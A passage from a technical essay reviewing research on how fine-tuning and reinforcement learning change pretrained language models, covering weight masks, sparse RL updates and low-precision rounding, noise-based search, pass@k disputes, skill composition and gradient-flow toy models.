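The proof puts no condition on what the target network does, so the random network would contain a close copy of a network that recognises cats or one that applies an arbitrary cipher. Yet nobody would say that the random network had already learned the cipher. The information about the cipher is in the mask, and the network learns the cipher when training finds that mask. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has about $2^{200{,}000}$ possible masks, far more than are needed to encode the secret cipher from the shift-adapter experiments.

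### Masks and grafts in pretrained models

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried masks on pretrained language models such as BERT in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. For each task, they learned which weights to set to zero and left the rest unchanged. This worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

This is closer to the hypothesis, because the weights that remain come from pretraining. But removing a weight can also give a unit a new function. If a unit computes $A - B$ from two inputs, removing the weight on $B$ makes it pass on $A$ alone. Learning masks for a random network of the same size would be an informative control. If the pretrained model needed much less data or a much simpler mask, the difference would measure what pretraining contributed.

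Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) looked for the weights that carry a newly learned skill in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model in the usual way, then copied selected weights from it into the pretrained model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The mask $\gamma$ marks the weights that take their tuned values. Panigrahi and colleagues optimised it to mark as few weights as possible. Grafting the marked weights, about 0.01% of the total, onto the pretrained model gave more than 95% of the tuned model's performance without any retraining. In models trained on several tasks, the weights selected for different tasks hardly overlapped.

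The grafted weights have the values that fine-tuning gave them, so the experiment shows where the change is but not what those weights did before. The small mask also depends on the search that found it, since fine-tuning changed many other weights and a different selection might have worked as well. Both papers studied small models on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. Later work on larger models counts every weight that changed instead of searching for the smallest set that suffices.

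### The small footprint of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, covering ten models and seven training methods and counting DPO as a form of RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, and the paper summarises the changed weights as a subnetwork of 5% to 30% of the model. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with RL directly from a base model for about 8,000 steps, and 86% of its weights were unchanged.

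They then trained two models again from the start, one with DPO and one with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, but froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. Average scores rose slightly, from 40.3% to 41.9% for DPO and from 69.8% to 72.2% for PRIME. About 94% of the DPO model's weights and 90.5% of the PRIME model's matched those of the fully trained models to within 0.00001.

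Mukherjee and colleagues think this goes beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, because training only the subnetwork recovers nearly the same model, not just the same accuracy. But the frozen weights had ended the first run unchanged, so freezing them should make little difference. The paper also reports that all the weights in the two trained models match to within 0.0001. At the learning rate in these runs, a weight would typically need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far, so most weights in the starting model might also be that close to their final values.

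Different runs changed many of the same weights. When only the random seed differed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, and 33% of those that changed in the other also changed in the first, compared with 23% and 13% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of training partly share a structure already in the pretrained model.

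The changes were spread over nearly all weight matrices and had almost full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move its output. In four models, the average rank of the changes was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, whereas LoRA restricts a change to a few directions.

Full rank is less informative than it seems. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, counted the directions whose strength was at least 1% of the strongest one's. An SFT update to a small Qwen model had 97% of the maximum and pure random noise had 99.6%. He also used stable rank, which compares the total strength of a change with that of its strongest direction:

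$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the change $\Delta W$, and the denominator is the squared strength of its strongest direction. This ratio was 4.5 times lower for the SFT update than for noise, so the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

In the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B, only 13% and 3% of the directions, respectively, were stronger than rounding errors could produce. When the weight change in such a model is measured as nearly full rank, most of the directions counted may therefore come from rounding errors.

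### What low precision hides

The same problem affects the count of changed weights. Training programs often keep two copies of a model's weights. The optimiser updates a precise copy in float32, a 32-bit format, and the model runs on a coarser copy in bfloat16, which has about eight significant binary digits. The gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 values grow with the size of the number.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) estimate that a weight $w$ must change by roughly $|w|/256$ before its bfloat16 copy changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical RL learning rate of 0.000003 moves the weight by about that much per step, so the bfloat16 copy would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. In five models, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each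 step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured single steps of GRPO on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and compared number formats:

| Format | Weights that changed per step |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

The training is the same in every row. The apparent subnetwork shrinks by a factor of more than 1,000 because the coarser formats round away more of the changes. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar figure for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which 1.27% of the float32 changes were still visible in bfloat16.

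Those figures are for single steps, and small steps can add up over a full run. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide more direct evidence in *RL's Razor*. They ran the same training entirely in float32, and the models performed identically, but the updates weren't sparse at all.

Even with the format fixed, the count depends on the rule for calling two weights equal. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. This misses some real changes, because bfloat16 values near 0.001 are closer together than that. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the unchanged share of one Mistral model in their appendix falls from 81% to 52%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a rule that scales with the weight and found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. They got 54% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity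 Curse*, got 77% for the same model with the fixed tolerance.

RL still changed fewer weights than SFT under either rule. Miahi and Belilovsky explain this by the low learning rates that RL needs to stay stable. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the data, because a model changes less when it trains on answers close to its own. In their comparison, SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 7% to 8% unchanged. Some of these models came from other developers, so the learning rate and length of training may have differed too.

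If a model runs in bfloat16, its tuned version differs from the starting checkpoint only in the weights whose changes remain after rounding, so those weights are responsible for everything it does differently. But training didn't necessarily select them. It moved nearly every weight, and rounding determined which changes remained.

### Why different runs change the same weights

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding creates much of the sparsity, since most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They argue that rounding can't explain which weights change. A weight that training pushes consistently in one direction will eventually cross the threshold, because the precise copy accumulates the updates.

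Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the positions of the changed weights had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60 between runs, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of the attention matrices. They attribute the pattern to the structure of the pretrained weights, which they say keeps RL updates away from the strongest directions in each matrix.

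Part of the overlap may arise simply because all runs from one checkpoint start with the same small weights, which need smaller changes to cross the rounding threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance would predict. The chance figures in both papers assume that weights of every size are equally likely to change, so they would underestimate the overlap between unrelated runs. A fairer baseline would match the weights by size.

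One of their experiments bears directly on circuits. What an attention head copies depends only on the product of $W_O$ and $W_V$. For any rotation $R$,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O R^\top)(R\, W_V)$$

Multiplying the matrices by $R$ and its inverse changes the individual weights but not what the head does. Zhu and colleagues did this in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and also reordered the heads in one of them. They then trained the model with RL. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others.

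They take this as proof that the structure of the pretrained weights determines which positions get updated. The result also shows that the shared positions don't identify a circuit. The rotated model does the same computation as the original, so it has the same heads with the same functions, yet training it changes a different set of positions.

Zhu and colleagues could nonetheless predict which weights would be useful to train before any training. They froze the weights that were both large and part of the strongest directions, which left about 70% trainable. RL on the remaining weights followed nearly the same course as RL on all of them and reached similar accuracy. Training only weights in the strongest directions worked worst. Their method forecasts better than CircuitLoRA, which needed a finished run, but it identifies weights that are easy to change rather than the weights the model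 uses for the task.

### From weights to circuits

Even a reliable list of changed weights wouldn't identify the parts of a circuit. The DPO stage changed about 19% of the weights in Tulu's 8-billion-parameter model, or 1.5 billion. Since the changes were spread fairly evenly, each attention head would have about 100,000 of them in its query matrix alone, whether or not it was part of the circuit being studied.

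Such changes can redirect a head. If training adds $\delta$ to the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the query matrix, the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \delta \, x_{i,b} \, k_{j,a}$$

where $x_{i,b}$ is one number in the vector for token $i$, $k_{j,a}$ is one number in the key for token $j$, and a constant scaling factor is left out. One such change is tiny, but 100,000 of them can add up to a preference for different tokens, or they can cancel out.

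The positions don't show what a model learned either. Altaf trained a small Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model chose the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, which is no better than guessing. Yet the strongest directions of the two updates overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs with different seeds (0.28). By chance, the overlap would be 0.02 to 0.04. The experiment used only one model, which learned its preferences only moderately well, and half of the pairs had the same labels in both runs. But the result suggests that much of what separate runs have in common comes from the model and the training setup, whatever the task.

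RL runs can also change the weights in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RL models that started from the same checkpoint and trained on mathematics. In each layer, the two updates were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions had almost nothing in common. Averaging the weights of two such models made them worse at school mathematics, although averaging had helped with SFT models. Wu and colleagues conclude that each RL run strengthens a different circuit for the same task. But they didn't look for circuits, and very different changes to the weights can have the same effect on an attention head.

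The exact combination of changes matters. Altaf added random changes to the weights of a small Qwen base model, matching the size of the change that real post-training made to each matrix. This cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from about 60% to between 4% and 6%, although random weight changes sometimes help a model. Random changes with the same pattern of strong and weak directions as the real ones were no better.

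Connecting the changed weights to a circuit requires an experiment that studies both in the same model. One could take a tuned model with a known circuit and reset the changed weights in the circuit's heads to their pretrained values, then separately reset an equal number of changed weights elsewhere. If only the first reset removed the gain on the task, the gain would depend on changes within the old circuit. One would still have to test what the heads do to learn whether those changes had strengthened the circuit or rewired it.

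## Could the model already do the task before fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens what a model already has, a much simpler method than training should get the base model to do the task. Researchers have tested this by adding random noise to models and by having them answer the same question many times.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise to all the weights of pretrained models and counted how often a noisy copy did better than the original. They call this rate the solution density:

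$$\delta(m) = P\left[\, s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m \,\right]$$

where $s$ is the score on a task, $\theta$ the original weights, $\epsilon$ the noise and $m$ the improvement required. If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies gain at least five points, the density for that margin is 0.03.

In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size. The noisy copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. These models were already instruction-tuned, so the density doesn't describe the raw pretrained model.

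Varied pretraining data also seems to matter. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue simple curves and tested it on a straight line. When the training data mixed lines with several kinds of wave, some copies of the network with added noise continued the line well. Noise did not help an untrained network, or one trained only on lines, which had no room to improve.

They turned the idea into a training method called RandOpt, which uses no gradients:

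1. Make up to 5,000 copies of the model, each with different noise.
2. Score every copy on a small set of training questions.
3. Keep the best copies, usually 50.
4. Have all of them answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

For models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same training compute. The comparison favours RandOpt, because it combined 50 answers per question while the PPO and GRPO models gave one. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, the other methods also improved when their final answer was chosen by a vote over 50 answers. RandOpt did much worse when it kept only one copy of the model.

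The search adds very little information about the task. A mask over random weights can encode a whole solution, but choosing the best of 5,000 copies supplies only about 12 bits. That is a tenth of what it can take to specify the letter cipher from the shift-adapter experiments. Choosing the best 50 supplies about 400 bits. If the selected copies are much better at mathematics, nearly all of that ability must come from earlier training.

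Some of the improvement came from better formatting, though. Gan and Isola examined the gains of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with a strict answer format. RandOpt reached 86.7%. About three fifths of its gain, 19.0 points, came from questions where the original model had found the right number but written it in the wrong format. The other 12.3 points came from questions where the original model's number had been wrong. Those points include the benefit of voting, so they don't show how much any single copy had improved. A large part of GRPO's gain on the same questions also came from formatting.

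### Random changes to the output

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then looked for the smallest change that would produce them. Adding noise to a single layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was enough for much of the improvement on Countdown. They then left all the weights alone and added noise only to the logits:

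$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma \epsilon_i$$

Here $\ell$ contains the model's own logits, $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $\sigma$ sets their size. Each copy $i$ keeps the same list for every token it writes and every question it answers. For example, one copy might always be slightly more likely to write "so", and another to write "but". The rest of the procedure is the same as in RandOpt.

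The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The last column takes the most common of 50 answers from the unchanged model, which picks each token with some randomness. It uses no added noise or selection.

| Task | One answer | Noise in all weights | Noise in logits | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
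| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (harder competitions) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (short stories) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

The weight-noise results come from a search over 5,000 copies, and the logit-noise results from a search over 1,000. In another comparison, with 5,000 copies each, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise did significantly better on three reasoning combinations and significantly worse on three non-reasoning ones.

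Voting can help this much because the right answer only has to be the most common one. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different wrong answers. Out of 50 answers, about 20 will be right, so the vote will almost always succeed, even though each answer is still only 40% likely to be right.

Selection matters more for weak models, whose right answers may be too rare to win a vote. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached at most 34.3% with voting alone and 37.4% with weight noise and selection.

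Noise in the logits doesn't change what the network computes from a given text, and it affects later computation only by changing which tokens the model writes. The gains therefore don't require a new circuit or a stronger one. This undermines the claim that the improvement comes from expert models close to the original weights, but it supports the broader idea that the original model could already do much of the task. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in the surrounding weights, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while solution density kept rising up to 32 billion.

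Testing noisy copies one at a time removes the effect of voting. For each of 18 models, Gröger and colleagues made 300 noisy copies, kept the best 20, and checked whether these also beat the original on new questions. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had at least one copy that did. On average, only a fifth of the 20 selected copies were still better on the new questions, so many of them had been selected by luck.

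They relate these experts to the shift adapter, which adds one constant vector per layer. For nine behaviours, they rotated and rescaled a trained vector to measure how far it could move before losing half its effect. Random search found an expert for none of the behaviours with the narrowest quarter of these ranges, and for 17% of those with the widest quarter. This fits their view that noise sometimes pushes the model into a state where it uses an ability it already has. But this is only a correlation, and the trained vectors also worked better for behaviours with wider ranges.

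### What many tries can reveal

A model may also be able to solve a problem but do so too rarely for an ordinary test to notice. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With a 2% chance per attempt, pass@1 is 2%, but pass@100 is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%.

A model that scores higher on average with one try per question can score lower with many tries. Suppose the base model has a 30% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 2% chance on a hard one, while the tuned model has 90% and 0%. With one try, the base model averages 16% and the tuned model 45%. With 100 tries, the chance of at least one correct answer averages 93% for the base model and 50% for the tuned model. In this example, fine-tuning has made the model more reliable on the easy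 question but unable to answer the hard one.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

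The crossover also appeared during training. In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, one base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could solve.

With so many attempts, a model may guess right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on questions it rarely got right. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results showed the same crossover, and luck is a less likely explanation for them because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

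To test whether the trained model's reasoning was already available to the base model, the researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. The base model gave the trained model's answers low perplexity, similar to that of its own more typical answers. The test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so one very unlikely token barely changes it. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 raises perplexity by less than 1%. The base model might therefore assign high probability to nearly all of a solution and still almost never produce the step that makes it work.

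Part of the loss at large $k$ may come from how RL samples answers. In the controlled runs, the model wrote eight answers to each question. If it solves a question 2% of the time, eight answers have only a 15% chance of including a right one to reinforce. With 32 answers, the chance would be 48%. Yue and colleagues tried 32 and found that pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

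DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from a stronger model, had a pass@k that stayed well above its base model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of supervised fine-tuning can add new reasoning patterns, while the RL methods they tested only make existing ones more likely.

Even if that is right, it is stronger evidence about what the model can write than about its circuits. If the base model writes a correct and valid solution, its existing parts are enough to produce that solution. But the tuned model may use other parts to reach the same answer. In Countdown, for example, one model could solve the puzzle by trying combinations until one works, and another by working backwards from the target.

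The conclusion also applies only to the tasks and amount of training tested. If the base model can already solve most problems within a few hundred attempts, there is little need for RL to teach it another method. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve.

### Skills that the model has to combine

Combining skills is the hardest case for the hypothesis, because the model may have both skills but lack the connection between them. To test this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated letters, turning "aabbc" into "abc", and another puts quotation marks around every letter. The functions have meaningless names, so the model can't work out from the name what a function does.

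The researchers first used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They then trained it further, without showing the definitions again, and tested it on combinations of functions it hadn't seen in this second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
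| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practising individual functions wasn't enough for the model to learn to combine them, and neither was supervised fine-tuning on correct combinations. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on longer chains, from 1% to about 15% for chains of four functions.

The pass@k results were the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, a model trained with RL on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On easier problems, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is why tests that mix easy and hard problems can hide new skills.

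However, a widening gap on long problems could come from greater reliability at each step rather than a new skill. Before RL on pairs of functions, accuracy was about 5% on problems with three functions and 1% on problems with four. Afterwards, it was about 30% and 15%. Adding the fourth function therefore cut accuracy by a factor of five before RL and a factor of two afterwards. Gains in reliability at each step compound over a long chain. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 30 steps about 0.002% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes them 21% of the time. Even 1,000 attempts would rarely reveal the ability in the weaker model, although it usually gets any given step right.

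The model's mistakes are better evidence of a change in method. On problems that combined three functions, the starting model ignored the combination in more than half of its failures and misread its structure in more than a third. After RL on pairs, it never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting one of the individual functions wrong. Another language model classified these mistakes, so the exact shares are less certain than the accuracy figures.

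Training on strings also helped with Countdown, though none of the models had done RL on it. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills through SFT solved 17% of the puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model with the same training on pairs but without the Countdown skills failed completely. Something about combining steps carried over to Countdown, but it helped only when the model already had the basic skills.

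RL could have connected the two circuits through the model's written reasoning, without adding a new edge inside the network. The model can write down the result of the first function, read it back and then apply the second. RL may only have taught it to work in this order, which is close to the switching view. A model that has to answer at once can't do this. It has to pass the first result to the second circuit inside the network, where the necessary connection may not exist.

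### When RL fails to combine skills

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a less favourable result in *Select and Improve*. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the steps or backwards from the result. They used SFT to teach it one or both strategies on problems with two to five steps, then used RL on problems with six to nine.

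| Strategies taught with SFT | Find the result: before → after RL | Find the start: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Guessing would be right about 9% of the time, since there are 11 possible answers. RL didn't improve accuracy when the only available strategy was barely better than guessing. If the model knew both strategies, it learned within about 40 training steps which one suited each problem, then became better at carrying them out, especially backwards reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call these two changes selection and improvement, which correspond roughly to switching and strengthening, although they didn't look at circuits.

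They then chained separate problems together, so that the answer to one was part of the next. When SFT had included chains of two, RL improved the model's performance on chains of three to five. When SFT had included only separate problems, RL did not improve performance, even though the model had both skills.

They note that this is in tension with the string experiment. The results may differ because the models were rewarded at different rates. Yuan and colleagues used RL to train their model on pairs, some of which it could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL on chains of at least three. If the model never completes one, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. RL might have succeeded if it had started with chains of two. If so, the failure would show that RL couldn't find the connection by chance, not that it can't strengthen one the model uses occasionally.

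Other studies also find that training on separate skills is often not enough for tasks that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well through RL but usually failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not teach the model to combine them.

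When training does include combinations, the benefit can extend to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) used RL to train models on joined pairs of existing mathematics problems, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of these chains, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 78%, compared with 58%. The models trained on the original problems could already solve many of the chains, so most of the gain could come from more reliable use of an existing ability.

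Both the length and the structure of a combination affect how hard it is to learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. RL improved models' performance on tree shapes they hadn't seen in training, but the models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Trees with most of the calculation on the right-hand side remained difficult even when they were no deeper than the others. If RL had taught one general method for combining calculations, trees of the same depth would probably differ less in difficulty.

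A simple experiment could test whether the starting model lacked a connection between the two functions or had one but failed to use it. Researchers could give the model a partial solution that already contains the first function's result and ask it to continue. If it applies the second function correctly, it could already use a written result, and RL mainly had to teach it to write that result down. If it fails, but gets the second function right when tested on that function alone, the connection was probably missing.

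## Does gradient descent work by amplifying existing paths?

If a task requires connecting two skills and the model lacks that connection, fine-tuning has to build it, so amplification alone can't explain how the model learns the task. A toy model with a few weights shows when gradient descent amplifies a working path and when it builds up one that previously had no effect.

### Two paths that do the same job

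Suppose several parallel paths carry a signal from the input to the output. Each path is a chain of weights, and its strength $s$ is their product. The strengths add up to a total $S$, which training should bring to 1, so the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-S)^2$. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a path with two weights, $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-S) \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-S)$$

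and therefore

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(1-S)$$

If the two weights are equal, $a^2$ and $b^2$ both equal $s$, so the path grows at rate $2s(1-S)$. A path that is ten times as strong therefore grows ten times as fast, so training amplifies both paths and keeps the ratio of their strengths constant. For example, paths that start at strengths of 0.10 and 0.01 end at 0.91 and 0.09.

How much faster the stronger path grows depends heavily on the number of weights in each path. With three equal weights, the growth rate is $3s^{4/3}(1-S)$, so the stronger path grows faster even relative to its size. With one weight per path, both paths grow at the same rate. The table shows the final strengths of paths that start at 0.10 and 0.01.

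| Weights per path | Strong path | Weak path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 10 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.023 | 42 to 1 |

A signal in a transformer passes through many matrices between input and output. If its paths behave like these, training should favour the ones that are already strong.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the same equation for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. They showed that, from suitable starting weights, such a network learns a task as separate input-output patterns, and that each pattern's strength grows like a path with equal weights. The strength stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off.

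A path's starting strength determines how long the slow phase lasts. In the toy model, a single path with two weights takes 1.1 units of time to rise from 0.1 to half its target, and 4.6 units if it starts at 0.0001. With three weights, the times are 1.2 and 20.7. Pretraining can therefore make fine-tuning much faster by leaving useful paths at moderate strength. Saxe and colleagues found that this works only if pretraining has separated the patterns the new task needs. They also warn that their solutions may become inaccurate once a nonlinear network leaves its nearly linear early phase.

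### Why shared parts learn faster

Paths in real networks also share weights. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies linear networks with gates that switch paths on or off for each input. In these networks, the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over all the active paths that run through it, so a matrix that belongs to many paths usually learns faster.

In one experiment, a network mapped seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output through a shared middle layer. Training covered only four outputs for each input, or 28 of the 49 possible routes. All 28 routes used the middle weights, but only four used any given input or output matrix, so the middle weights learned faster. After training, the network also gave the right answers on the 21 untrained routes.

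This is a reason to expect gradient descent to favour parts that many tasks can use. The experiment shows which paths learn fastest once the gates are fixed, but because the researchers set the gates themselves, it doesn't show how a transformer would learn to send a signal along one path rather than another.

### Building a path that had no effect

Gradient descent cannot strengthen a path whose weights are all zero, because each weight's gradient is also zero. If only one weight is zero, that weight has a nonzero gradient, so the path starts to grow even though it had no effect before.

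A path that starts with zero strength can overtake an established one. Suppose an old path has two equal weights and a strength of 0.1, while a new path has weights of 0 and 1. At the start, the old path grows at the rate $0.2(1-S)$ and the new one at $1-S$, which is five times as fast. The old path ends at a strength of 0.31 and the new one at 0.69. Ablating the new path before training would have had no effect.

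The difference $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant during gradient flow, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli point out. Calling its size $c$, the growth rate of a two-weight path is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \sqrt{c^2 + 4s^2}\;(1-S)$$

When $s$ is much larger than $c$, the rate is close to $2s(1-S)$, so training amplifies existing paths. When $s$ is much smaller than $c$, the rate is close to $c(1-S)$ and hardly depends on the path's strength. Whether gradient descent amplifies a path therefore depends on how evenly the path's strength is spread over its weights.

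LoRA's update to the pretrained weights grows from zero. The added matrix $B$ starts at zero, but $A$ usually starts at random values, as *HRP* (2025) points out. The gradient for $B$ therefore generally isn't zero, and training can begin. If both matrices started at zero, they would stay at zero. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) studies a simplified case in which the frozen weights solve the old task perfectly and the new task needs a different matrix. It proves that gradient flow can get arbitrarily close to the new matrix if LoRA starts from small, suitably chosen values.

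An edge between two attention heads can also grow from zero. Let the vector $u$ be what the earlier head writes to the residual stream, and $v$ the direction in which the later head reads. The strength of the edge is $u \cdot v$, which is zero if the two are perpendicular, however long they are. If this edge is one of the paths in the toy model, its strength grows at the rate

$$\frac{d(u \cdot v)}{dt} = \left(|u|^2 + |v|^2\right)(1-S)$$

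Two heads that are both active but unconnected can begin to form a connection from the first gradient step. In a pretrained model, missing connections are probably more often between active heads than between inactive ones. In these cases, gradient descent can rewire a circuit without starting from a weak version of the right connection.

The connection grows only if passing the signal along would reduce the loss on average. Both heads may also serve other functions, so turning $u$ towards $v$ could harm other abilities. The path also can't be missing more than one link. If it has three weights and two of them are zero, no weight has a gradient, so the path never starts to grow.

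### How pretraining tilts the outcome

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) added a pretraining stage to networks made of parallel two-weight paths, with a separate pair of paths for each input feature. After pretraining, they kept the first-layer weights, set every output weight to the same value $\gamma$, and trained the network on a new task.

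When many solutions fit the new data, fine-tuning picks the one with the lowest total penalty. For a feature $d$ that the solution uses with a small strength $z$, their formula comes to about $z^2 / (2r_d)$. If pretraining started from very small weights, then

$$r_d \approx 2(1+\lambda)\,|\beta_d| + \gamma^2$$

where $\beta_d$ is the strength that pretraining gave the feature. The number $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative if the first layer started out smaller than the output layer.

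A feature with a large $r_d$ is easy for the network to use, so features from pretraining have an advantage. But $\gamma^2$ is the same for all features, including those that pretraining never used. If $\gamma$ is large, pretraining hardly affects which features the network uses. If $\gamma$ is small and $\lambda$ is close to −1, the network tends to use features from pretraining, but mainly the few that the new task needs. Anguita and colleagues found that this combination works best when the new task uses a subset of the old features. The same settings affected performance on new examples in image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

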